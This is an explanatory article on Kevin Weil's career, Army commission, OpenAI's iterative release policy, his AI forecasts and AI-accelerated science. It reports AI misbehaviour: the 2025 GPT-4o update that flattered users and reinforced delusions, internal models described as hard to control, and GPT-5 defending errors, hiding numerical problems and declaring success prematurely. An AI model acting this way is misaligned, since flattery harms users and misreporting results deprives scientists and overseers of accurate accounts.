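# Kevin Weil on OpenAI's products, AGI timelines and AI-accelerated science

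## Kevin Weil's career and his Army commission

Kevin Weil is an American technology executive who was OpenAI's chief product officer from June 2024 until the autumn of 2025. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that gave most people their first experience of advanced AI, and Weil ran the teams that turned the company's research into ChatGPT and other products. He then led an OpenAI unit that tried to speed up scientific research with AI. His views on when to release AI, how quickly it will improve and what it will do for science carry weight because he saw unreleased systems and knew how people used the released ones, but it was also his job to sell them, which is a reason for some caution.

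Weil repeatedly uses the terms AGI, agent and reasoning model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most things people can do. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, instead of only answering questions. A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in working through a problem in steps before it answers.

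### From physics to OpenAI

Weil studied physics and mathematics at Harvard and began a physics PhD at Stanford, expecting to become a professor, but left with a master's degree. In *How to Build Viral Products* (2025), a talk to startup founders, he explained that the woman he later married had worked at startups through college, and that he had not known such a life existed. He said he could write code and ship it to a million people the next day, or perhaps make one contribution to physics over 40 years.

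His first startups failed. He joined Twitter as an engineer when it had about 40 employees and rose to head of product over roughly seven years. In 2016 he moved to Facebook, where he was head of product at Instagram and then co-founded Libra, a cryptocurrency project the company eventually abandoned. He was later president for product and business at Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph the whole Earth every day. Fintool's *Kevin Weil*, a profile on a financial data site, dates that job from April 2021 to May 2024.

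Weil joined OpenAI partly by accident. He had known Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for years and used to call him when between jobs. After one such call, Altman introduced him to companies working on nuclear fusion, and Weil nearly joined one. After a later call, Altman suggested OpenAI itself. Weil told this story in *Open AI Insider on GPT-5, AGI & the Great AI Race* (2025), an interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, and said he had been ready to work at OpenAI for free.

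### What the chief product officer ran

OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment on 10 June 2024 and gave Weil the task of applying its research to products for consumers, developers and businesses. He was responsible for ChatGPT and the API, which outside programmers use to build on OpenAI's models, and later for Codex, a coding agent. He did not oversee research or data centres. Weil told Diamandis that "Mark" (Mark Chen, the chief research officer) led research and "Greg" (Greg Brockman, the company's president) led infrastructure.

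Weil did not direct the research that produced each new model, so his predictions about future models are those of a well-placed colleague of the researchers. He said that people inside OpenAI often had only a rough sense of what the next model would be good at, and sometimes found out after the launch. Some researchers, however, worked closely with his product teams, and he credited that collaboration with producing the company's agents and deep research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes a report.

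The main launches of his time in the job were these:

- o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024
- Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025
- deep research, in February 2025
- the Codex coding agent, in May 2025
- GPT-5, in August 2025, when by Weil's account about 700 million people were using the company's products

In September 2025 Weil announced OpenAI for Science, a research unit he would lead as a vice-president. He left OpenAI on 17 April 2026, as the company split the unit among other teams. In October 2026 he launched Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry and had raised $215 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

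### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025, while still running OpenAI's products, Weil joined the Army Reserve as a lieutenant colonel, along with three other technology executives. Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, administered the oath of office. The others were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024 and was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. Their unit is Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. According to Task & Purpose, the number refers to the code a web server returns when it has created something new.

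The U.S. Army said in *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) that the unit was meant to have senior executives serve part-time as advisers on specific technical problems, and to encourage other technologists to serve without giving up their careers. The Army tied the unit to a wider reform meant to make the force "leaner, smarter, and more lethal". Col. Dave Butler, a spokesman, described a more modest role in Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). He said the executives would advise on broad questions, such as how to recruit and train technical people, and would have little to do with major purchases. In a photo caption from the ceremony, the Army Reserve credited Weil with expertise in AI, scaling technology platforms, and satellites and geospatial technology.

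Steven Levy's WIRED column *What Big Tech’s Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the unit came about. The idea came from Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's first chief talent management officer, who met Sankar at a conference in early 2024. Parmeter wanted senior executives to be able to serve immediately and keep their jobs. Sankar volunteered and helped recruit the other three. The Army held no open competition for the first four places, and Parmeter defended this by saying the program was a pilot with an unknown outcome. A public application page followed.

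Some accounts of the terms of service are hard to reconcile. According to Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually* (2025), an Army spokesman said in June 2025 that the four would serve one weekend a month and two full weeks a year, like other reservists, which comes to about 38 days. WIRED reported a commitment of roughly 120 hours a year, some of it remote, and Baker (2026), in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*, gave a minimum of 112 hours, or 14 eight-hour days. The lower figures are probably more reliable, since Baker's dates from after the unit's first year. Reports of the initial training range from two weeks to four. The executives skipped ordinary basic training.

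It is also unclear whether Weil could go to war. The Army told WIRED that it would not send the four into battle, but Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called them "deployable assets" in a January 2026 interview that appears in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

Weil told Levy he accepted the commission because Sankar had asked him, he wanted to help, and the idea sounded amazing. He thought Silicon Valley's attitude had changed for the better: "Ten years ago this probably would have gotten me canceled." Levy wondered why Weil could not give the same advice as a civilian, since the Pentagon already had one programme for outside advisers and another that brought in technology workers full-time for up to two years. Weil replied that soldiers would take advice more seriously from someone who wore the same uniform and had sworn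 the same oath. Miller made the same argument from the Army's side. It is plausible, but neither man offered evidence for it, and the rank could as easily cause resentment, because most officers need more than a decade to become lieutenant colonels. Weil seemed aware of this, and said he was sensitive about the title and wanted to earn it.

### OpenAI's defence work and the conflict of interest

Three days after the ceremony, OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot programme with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's examples were mostly administrative: health care for service members, purchasing data, and cyber defence. The Pentagon described the work more broadly, saying the prototypes would serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025).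 OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in 2024 but still barred customers from developing weapons with its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. OpenAI was also working with Anduril, a defence contractor, on air defence.

There is no evidence that Weil had a part in any of these deals, although the timing looked bad. OpenAI did not mention him in its announcement, and the press reports that mentioned the two events together did not say that one had led to the other. The Pentagon initially committed only $1.9 million, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*, and even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported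 that the same office made awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. None of those companies had an executive in the detachment, so a company evidently did not need one to win a contract.

The objection holds even without a corrupt bargain. Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, analysts and congressional aides for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). They strongly supported bringing civilian technologists into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had done it, because the executives kept their jobs and did not have to step back from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Several officials warned that future contracts with those companies would look like favouritism whether or not they were. The executives stood to gain more from regular contact with senior Army leaders than from the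 pay, which is roughly $10,000 a year for a part-time officer of that rank.

On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate all four appointments. In its letter, which MeriTalk reported, the group cited the federal law that keeps officials out of government matters in which they or their employers have a financial stake. It argued that AI company executives advising the military on AI could hardly avoid such matters and might use non-public information to help their employers. It alleged a risk of self-dealing but did not accuse Weil of any particular act. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* mentioned the request in June 2026 but no investigation.

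Levy also questioned whose interests Weil would serve when OpenAI decided what the military could do with its models. OpenAI prohibited uses that harm people, while the Army had commissioned Weil as part of an effort to become more lethal. Weil answered that his service was a personal matter and that the military has many uses for AI that do not involve killing. The second point is true, but it does not settle whose side he would take when his two employers disagreed. Parmeter thought the officers' wider perspective would be an advantage when their companies made such decisions, which suggests that military service might influence those decisions.

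The Army first replied that the executives would make no purchasing decisions and that it would set up firewalls. Butler also pointed to precedent, and the Army's examples included the president of General Motors, whom it commissioned in 1942. The comparison is weak on conflicts of interest because those men served full-time during world wars, while Weil and the others kept working for companies that sell to the Pentagon. A month later, according to Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025), Army lawyers had yet to work out what would count as a conflict, and an official could not name any projects.

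By June 2026 the Army had a fuller and better answer than it had in 2025. Lt. Col. Orlandon Howard, a spokesman, told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing vendors. These rules deal best with the simplest conflict, an officer steering a contract to his own company. They do less to keep what an executive learns in the Army from influencing his work at the company, and Howard's statement leaves open whether a member must also stay out of his employer's sales to the Pentagon.

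Strict recusal also limits how the Army can use its recruits. Miller said that Sankar could not work on AI programmes in his reserve role and had helped with talent management instead. If the same rule applied to Weil while he was at OpenAI, he could not advise the Army on AI, the field he worked in.

### What the unit has done since

Little about the detachment's work is public. In *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the U.S. Army credited the first four members with influencing its analysis of munitions supply chains, its investment in the industrial base, and its strategies for autonomous systems and for countering drones. Miller gave DefenseScoop slightly more detail, saying the group had helped the Army place software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, look for ways to make critical munitions faster,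 and adapt self-driving car technology to aerial and maritime robots. Neither account attributes any of this work to Weil individually or includes results that an outsider could check.

The Army was satisfied enough with the programme to commission three more executives on 10 June 2026: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company; Sam Pullara of Sutter Hill Ventures, an investment firm; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. It had by then cut the time needed to bring in such officers from more than 18 months to about six.

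Weil appears to have stayed in the Army Reserve after leaving OpenAI. The Nature Conservancy's board biography, *Kevin Weil*, lists his later post at Warp Sciences and still describes him as a lieutenant colonel in the Reserve. The original complaint centred on his employment at OpenAI, which he has now left, but other conflicts of interest remain possible because he also sits on the boards of Cisco, the networking company, and Stoke Space, which builds rockets.

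## Releasing AI early, and his forecasts for agents, coding and AGI

Weil bases both his release policy and his forecasts on the premise that AI models get much better every few months. In April 2025 he told Lenny's Podcast that computers gain some entirely new ability about every two months. He called the model anyone uses today "the worst AI model you will ever use for the rest of your life", according to Lenny Distilled's *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills* (2025). According to the host's episode notes in Lenny's Newsletter, OpenAI was releasing a new reasoning model every three to four months, compared with six to nine for earlier generations. At that pace, a company that spends a year perfecting a product may finish it after a better model has made it obsolete, and abilities that look distant may arrive soon.

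In his August 2025 interview with Diamandis on the Moonshots Podcast (2025), Weil gave a technical reason to expect models to keep improving. OpenAI had long improved its models through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It could now also improve them by letting them think for longer before answering. The reasoning models in ChatGPT typically thought for about a minute and deep research for up to half an hour, and Weil saw no reason why a model should not spend two years on a problem. He pointed out that the mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years.

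### The case for iterative deployment

Diamandis asked how OpenAI decided what to launch and what to hold back, and whether it was metering out its technology at a set rate. "Not really," Weil replied. He described a policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems early and learning from their use. He said OpenAI did have more advanced work in-house, but it was still research that the company was learning to harness.

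Weil's main argument for releasing models early was that users find things testers miss. OpenAI tests its models internally and with outsiders, but 700 million people then try them in ways no test team would think of. He therefore thought it better to release a model "even when you don't know the full set of capabilities", as he put it on Lenny's Podcast, and improve it in public.

The best example he gave was the reasoning model o1, which was good at hard scientific problems but a poor choice for relationship advice or everyday facts. OpenAI released o1 as a separate model instead of waiting to combine its new ability with everything else ChatGPT did. It saw where people found o1 useful, then merged the two lines of models in GPT-5 about a year later. Meanwhile, users faced a confusing menu of models, which at one point included both o4-mini and 4o-mini, and Weil accepted the criticism.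 The early release seems worthwhile, because users got a valuable tool many months sooner and the worst result was some confusion.

Weil also told Diamandis that Google, Anthropic and others were building good models, and that this was "motivation for us to also go faster". He thought AI would be less advanced and less widely available without this competition. That may well be true, but a rival's launch is a reason to hurry whether or not a model is ready, so the argument doesn't show that early release is safe.

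Weil likewise told startups to build products that the current model can barely support, because OpenAI would launch a better one in a couple of months and the product would then work well. He advised against products that patch a weakness in today's models, since the next model would probably fix the weakness and make the product unnecessary. The advice follows from his premise, and it also suits a company that sells access to its models. A startup that follows it has to survive and keep its customers until the better model arrives. Weil himself said on Lenny's Podcast that a model that is right 60% of the time calls for a very different product from one that is right 99.5% of the time.

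He said much less about safety. "We want to do it safely, obviously," he told Diamandis, and he called safety "its own sort of guard", separate from the general preference for early release. *Kevin Weil on OpenAI and the Future of AI Products*, Lenny's Podcast's written summary of the April interview, adds that when a model failed at something, OpenAI usually tried to improve the model rather than build safeguards around it, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The summary also describes product teams that could ship without being blocked by a launch review. He presumably meant ordinary product reviews, since OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch.

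The obvious objection is that some harms should be caught before release. Learning from use works when somebody notices the problem quickly, the company can reverse it, and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. A confusing list of model names easily meets these conditions, but a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers does not, because withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo the break-in. Weil's exception for catastrophic failures suggests that he would agree. Harms that nobody has classed as catastrophic in advance are harder cases, and OpenAI had one two weeks after the Lenny's Podcast episode came out.

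### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Weil was responsible for ChatGPT at the time, but OpenAI did not name the people who approved the launch in either of the two explanations it published.

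The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account on 2 May. The company had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers that users rated with a thumbs-up. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

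The checks before release gave mixed results. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. However, some of the experts who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the positive test results than to the experts' concerns and released the model. It later said this was "the wrong call".

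OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This gives Weil's argument some support. Within days, wide use exposed a problem that the tests had missed, and OpenAI quickly reversed the update. It concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems.

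But the episode does more to support the objection. People whose job was to notice such problems warned OpenAI before launch, and it overrode them because users had reacted well. User feedback had helped cause the problem in training and then helped hide it in the A/B test. Weil was right that a large public will find faults, but a thumbs-up measures whether people enjoyed an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

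The separation between safety and product decisions also failed. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. They largely didn't cover cases where the model encouraged an ordinary user's bad idea. OpenAI then promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when its statistics looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an extra testing phase for volunteers. With these sensible changes, OpenAI in effect admitted that its old process had let too much through.

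The damage the update did is hard to estimate. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, prompted by a New York Times article about people sent into a spiral by chatbot conversations, describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical review of OpenAI's explanations, argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions well before April and that the update made this much worse. The review also raises the question of how often ChatGPT reinforced delusions, but nobody seems to have had a good estimate.

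The update was also a small exception to Weil's recent claim that people would never again use a model as bad as today's, since the newer model was worse and OpenAI had to bring back an older one. An occasional bad release doesn't disprove the trend he described, but it does show that a newer model isn't automatically better in every respect. By August users had the opposite complaint, finding GPT-5 "a little bit wooden", in Weil's words, and OpenAI quickly made it warmer.

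### Models that OpenAI may not be able to release

OpenAI changed the policy in 2026, after Weil had left. In August it slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. This is still a form of iterative deployment, since OpenAI learns from use but starts with chosen users when the abilities are dangerous.

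Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

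Weil described a very different situation in 2025, when OpenAI's unreleased work was ahead of its products mainly because it was unfinished. Iterative deployment depends on the next system being safe enough for the public to try. If the employees are right, the strongest models no longer meet that condition. Keeping them in-house is not obviously safe either, as Anthropic argued in its own reply to Mills, because a model that resists control can do harm inside a company. Weil's policy still looks reasonable for systems whose failures are visible and reversible, but it offers little guidance for other systems.

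### 2025 as the year of agents

Apart from his forecast that 2026 would change science, Weil's dated predictions were about agents, coding and AI in general. He made the first in Davos, the Swiss town that hosts the World Economic Forum, on 21 January 2025. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* quotes him as calling 2025 "the year that we go from ChatGPT being this super smart thing" that answers questions "to ChatGPT doing things in the real world for you". He gave filling in forms and booking restaurants as examples, and said there was "no question" that OpenAI would be able to do this.

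OpenAI released the products on time, starting with Operator that same month. Weil's teams built them, so this part of the forecast was close to an announcement of his plans.

The way people used ChatGPT changed more slowly. In August 2025 Weil told Diamandis that ChatGPT was still "a pretty reactive product" that responded only when people asked it something. He wanted an assistant that would deal with his routine emails before he woke up. Weil correctly forecast what OpenAI would launch but was too optimistic about how soon agents would become the normal way to use ChatGPT.

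### Coding contests and software work

Weil's most precise forecast was about competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs to solve problems within a time limit. In early 2025 he said on the Indian podcast Overpowered that AI would overtake human coders by the end of the year, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark". Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* gives the rankings behind this claim. Among human competitors, OpenAI's o1-preview had ranked around millionth, the full o1 around thousandth, and the forthcoming o3 175th. Models still in training were already better, so he expected one to pass the remaining people within months.

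He was essentially right. By the August interview, an OpenAI model had come second in a programming competition. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11. This is good evidence for Weil's forecast, which he had limited to contests, though one contest does not prove that AI was better in every format.

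He was bolder about software work in general. The Overpowered hosts asked him about a prediction, which they attributed to Anthropic, that AI would automate 99% of coding by 2027. "I would be surprised if it is 2027," he said, adding that it would probably be sooner. He argued that writing good code depends on reasoning, so models that reason better would write better code.

That argument is too quick, because contests differ from jobs. A contest problem is short and completely specified, and a computer can check the answer. A working programmer has to find out what a customer wants, change a large body of existing code without breaking it, and decide when the result is good enough. A model could be among the best in the world at contests and still be unreliable at a programmer's job.

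The time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR, comes closer to real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced it as the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, around when Weil was citing a model that ranked 175th in the world, the longest time horizon was only about an hour.

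Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who attempted the same tasks. This strongly supports Weil's premise of rapid improvement, and is better evidence for it than a contest ranking.

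It does not show that AI has automated 99% of coding. A time horizon doesn't measure what share of the world's code AI writes, and when a model fails half of its longest tasks, someone still has to find the failures. Weil's forecast has a few weeks left. He correctly predicted the direction and was probably closer on speed than most people who doubted him in early 2025, but 99% was a very high share to predict, and there is no good evidence that AI has reached it.

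### AGI

Weil avoided a firm definition of AGI. In the Moonshots interview, he said one of OpenAI's tests was whether a model could do "economically valuable tasks", such as those that doctors, lawyers and bankers do every day. His example was building a financial model of a company. This test is practical, but it doesn't specify how many such tasks a model must do, or how reliably.

Weil did not say whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Diamandis closed the interview by asking whether the company had "fully reached AGI" and what the designer Jony Ive was making for it. Weil said he had been waiting to talk about this since they started, everyone laughed, and the recording ended. Earlier in the conversation, someone remarked that "arguably AGI is here" but unevenly distributed. The published transcript doesn't name the speaker, so it is unclear whether Weil said it. One of the hosts also recalled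 that OpenAI had decided against opening a Boston office because AGI would arrive before the office could matter. Weil replied only that the company was "very optimistic", then praised working in person.

He had been more willing to name a date at Davos in January 2025, when he suggested that AI might be better than people at most things before 2027. His evidence was again the models' climb from the millionth-best competitive programmer towards the top. The ranking showed how fast models could improve at one skill, but competitive programming suits AI training unusually well because a computer can grade millions of attempts at a problem and the model can learn from each one.

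Weil told Diamandis that models were running out of tests that were easy to grade, and that the remaining problems, such as financial modelling or creative writing, had no single right answer. He expected almost unlimited improvement on problems that were well specified and that a computer could score, such as chip design. He did not explain why progress should be as fast on problems that are neither well specified nor scorable by a computer.

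METR's results show the same split. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that called for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues say models are improving at such work too, so these weaknesses may be temporary, but they are a problem for a forecast about "most things" that runs only to the end of 2026.

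Opinion inside OpenAI goes further than that evidence. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), the company's chief futurist argued that society may already have entered an age of AGI without fully recognising it. Someone who judges AGI mainly by coding, mathematics and other work with checkable answers could reasonably agree and say that Weil's forecast came true early. That conclusion looks premature for jobs that consist largely of deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is any good.

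## The argument that AI will compress decades of science

In OpenAI's November 2025 podcast *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead*, Weil said that his new unit, OpenAI for Science, wanted to help scientists do the next 25 years of research in five. He thought people might feel the effects of AGI most profoundly through science.

He expected this because of a pattern he had seen at OpenAI. A model can't do a task at all, then it can barely do it, and six to twelve months later nobody would do the task without AI. a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*, an account of a talk to startup founders, gives his rough numbers for success rates, which go quickly from zero to 5 or 10%, and then to 60 or 80%. He thought frontier science was in the middle stage.

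According to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, Weil told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that models were not yet ready to make a groundbreaking discovery, but that speeding up science did not require an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". He said in Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026) that OpenAI wanted 100 scientists to win Nobel Prizes using its technology, rather than to win one itself.

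The lower bar makes it easier to show that AI helps scientists, but it is a poor match for the goal of fitting 25 years of science into five. Twenty-five years of research normally include a few ideas that redirect a field, and faster routine work may not produce those ideas five times as fast. There is also no agreed way to measure 25 years' worth of discovery, so it would be hard to tell whether anyone had met the goal.

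### How research would get faster

Weil's simplest route to faster science is literature search. A language model can search by concept instead of keyword, so it can find relevant work in another field or language. He described a researcher who was sure somebody had already had his idea but couldn't find the work. GPT-5 found a PhD thesis in German, from a field that used entirely different terms. Weil warned that he might have some details wrong, but Alex Lupsasca, a black-hole physicist at Vanderbilt University who had joined OpenAI, had a similar story. Lupsasca pasted an equation from his own work into ChatGPT, which identified it and pointed him to a paper on it. This is probably the safest use of AI in research, because a scientist can check the paper.

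AI can also speed up calculations. Lupsasca wanted a simple formula for an infinite sum that came up in his work on pulsars, rotating stars with strong magnetic fields. An OpenAI reasoning model worked for 11 minutes and produced an answer using an obscure identity from a 1950s Norwegian journal. The answer was wrong by one extra factor, which he easily found when he went through the derivation.

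Weil expected further gains because researchers could now explore more approaches, perhaps ten in an hour instead of two in a week. One mathematician told him they had dropped a promising direction because it lay outside their specialty, and planned to return to it with GPT-5's help. Weil also pointed to new proofs, and said that a model often finds mistakes when an answer is fed back into it.

The last route is robotic laboratories. A model would plan an experiment, refine it in simulation, send it to robots that work around the clock, and learn from the result. Parts of this already exist. The host of Accelerate Science Now cited a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, in which GPT-5 designed over 36,000 protein-synthesis experiments and cut costs by 40%. In NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, a researcher describes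 spending more time designing her experiments because a robot does the bench work overnight. But standard automation works with only about 5% of the instruments on a scientist's bench, according to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*. Medra, the company in that article, is trying to solve this with robot arms that handle ordinary instruments as a person would.

### The black-hole problem and low pass rates

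Lupsasca's best-known example shows how much a model can do and how much help it may need. In June 2025 he published new symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. These symmetries are transformations that turn one solution of the equation into another, and they help explain why, in general relativity, a steady tidal pull does not deform a black hole.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, challenged Lupsasca to give GPT-5 Pro a hard problem, so Lupsasca asked it for the symmetries of that equation. The model thought for about five minutes and wrongly answered that there were none. Chen suggested an easier question. Lupsasca started a new conversation and asked about the same equation in empty, flat space, with the black hole's mass and spin set to zero. The model found those symmetries in ten and a half minutes. He then repeated the original question in the same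 conversation, and after 18 minutes the model gave the correct answer.

This was impressive, because Lupsasca considered the calculation at the edge of his own abilities. But he already knew the answer, so he could see that the first reply was wrong and the last one was right. A physicist working on an open question might have believed the first reply and stopped. Lupsasca said the warm-up was the obvious one for a human to try, and that models should get better at thinking of such steps themselves.

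Weil thought the most interesting research problems were those where a model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that produce the right answer, was low but not zero. He thought people often gave up on these problems too early.

In his example, the model has a 5% pass rate. If each attempt is independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 14% after three attempts, 40% after ten and 51% after fourteen. Someone who stops after three will usually conclude that the model can't solve the problem, when a few dozen more attempts would probably have worked.

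Repeated attempts only help if somebody can pick out the right answer. Fourteen attempts at a 5% pass rate produce about 13 wrong answers on average, many of them plausible. If a computer can check the proofs, ruling out the wrong ones takes little time. But if an expert needs a day to check each one, finding a correct answer will take about 20 days on average, which may be longer than solving the problem by hand. Real attempts also aren't fully independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake.

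A model that criticises its own work would reduce the checking but not remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that it accepts every right answer and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. With a 5% pass rate, it would accept five right answers and nine or ten wrong ones from 100 attempts, so about two-thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong.

### The GPT-5 case studies

OpenAI published its main evidence on 20 November 2025. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects short accounts by scientists who used the model in mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science. Weil was one of the 14 authors, half of whom worked at OpenAI. The accounts cover rediscoveries of known results, literature searches, work done jointly with GPT-5, and new results. Many include the full conversation with the model.

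The paper has four new results in mathematics, all of which the human authors checked. One solved an Erdős problem, another gave new limits on online algorithms (which must make decisions before they see all their data), and a third proved inequalities about small patterns inside tree-shaped networks. The fourth answered a question from 2012 about a network that grows one node at a time, where a hidden number *w* influences which nodes attract new links. The question was whether someone can work out *w* from a single snapshot of the network.

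GPT-5 suggested counting the leaves, the nodes with only one link. In a large network, the share of leaves rises steadily from two-thirds when *w* is 1 towards three-quarters as *w* grows, so measuring the share reveals *w*. A version of GPT-5 with extra software around it produced the main argument but left out some details. When the researchers asked the ordinary version to fill these in, it made several false starts, and they wrote a simpler proof of one step themselves.

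Other contributors reported large time savings. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt, had spent about six months on an integral for the gravitational waves from cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, and had solved only half of the simplest case. GPT-5 Pro solved the other half in 40 minutes, after an earlier attempt had run for hours without an answer. Brian Spears, a fusion physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimated that six hours with GPT-5 had replaced six person-months of work, which he called a factor of about 1,000. Six person-months is roughly 960 working hours, so by his own estimate the factor is closer to 160. That would still be remarkable, but it depends on his guess at how long the work would have taken without GPT-5.

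Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, was more reserved. He had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution to his research. In one of his examples, GPT-5 found a proof in 22 seconds and saved him one to three hours.

Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 could make mistakes confidently and then defend them, and that small changes in a prompt could change the result. In one case it gave two computer scientists an elegant proof of a result they had wondered about for years. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier, which GPT-5 had not mentioned.

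The larger problem is that the paper includes only cases that scientists thought worth writing up, and does not count how many others tried GPT-5 on similar problems and got nothing useful. These cases show that the model can sometimes save an expert a great deal of time, but the 25-years-in-five claim depends on how much faster the average scientist works, which they can't show.

When he launched OpenAI for Science, Weil (2025) made a good test result sound like a new advance. He wrote that GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in one of Sébastien Bubeck's papers by 50%. The bound concerned how large a step a standard optimisation method can take while its progress still follows a smooth, convex curve. GPT-5 raised the guaranteed step size from 1/*L* to 1.5/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the slope of the function being optimised can change. But three other researchers wrote the paper, and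 they had already proved the best possible bound, 1.75/*L*, in a later version. Bubeck had given GPT-5 the first version to see whether it could rediscover the improvement, and it got part of the way.

### Objections from working scientists

The MIT Technology Review article that carried Weil's January interview also quoted less enthusiastic scientists. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that companies train language models to validate their users, whereas science needs tools that challenge people. The case studies support his objection. Gowers found that when he offered GPT-5 a vague idea, it tended to tell him the idea worked and write a justification that failed on inspection. Spears found that it hid numerical problems and declared success too early.

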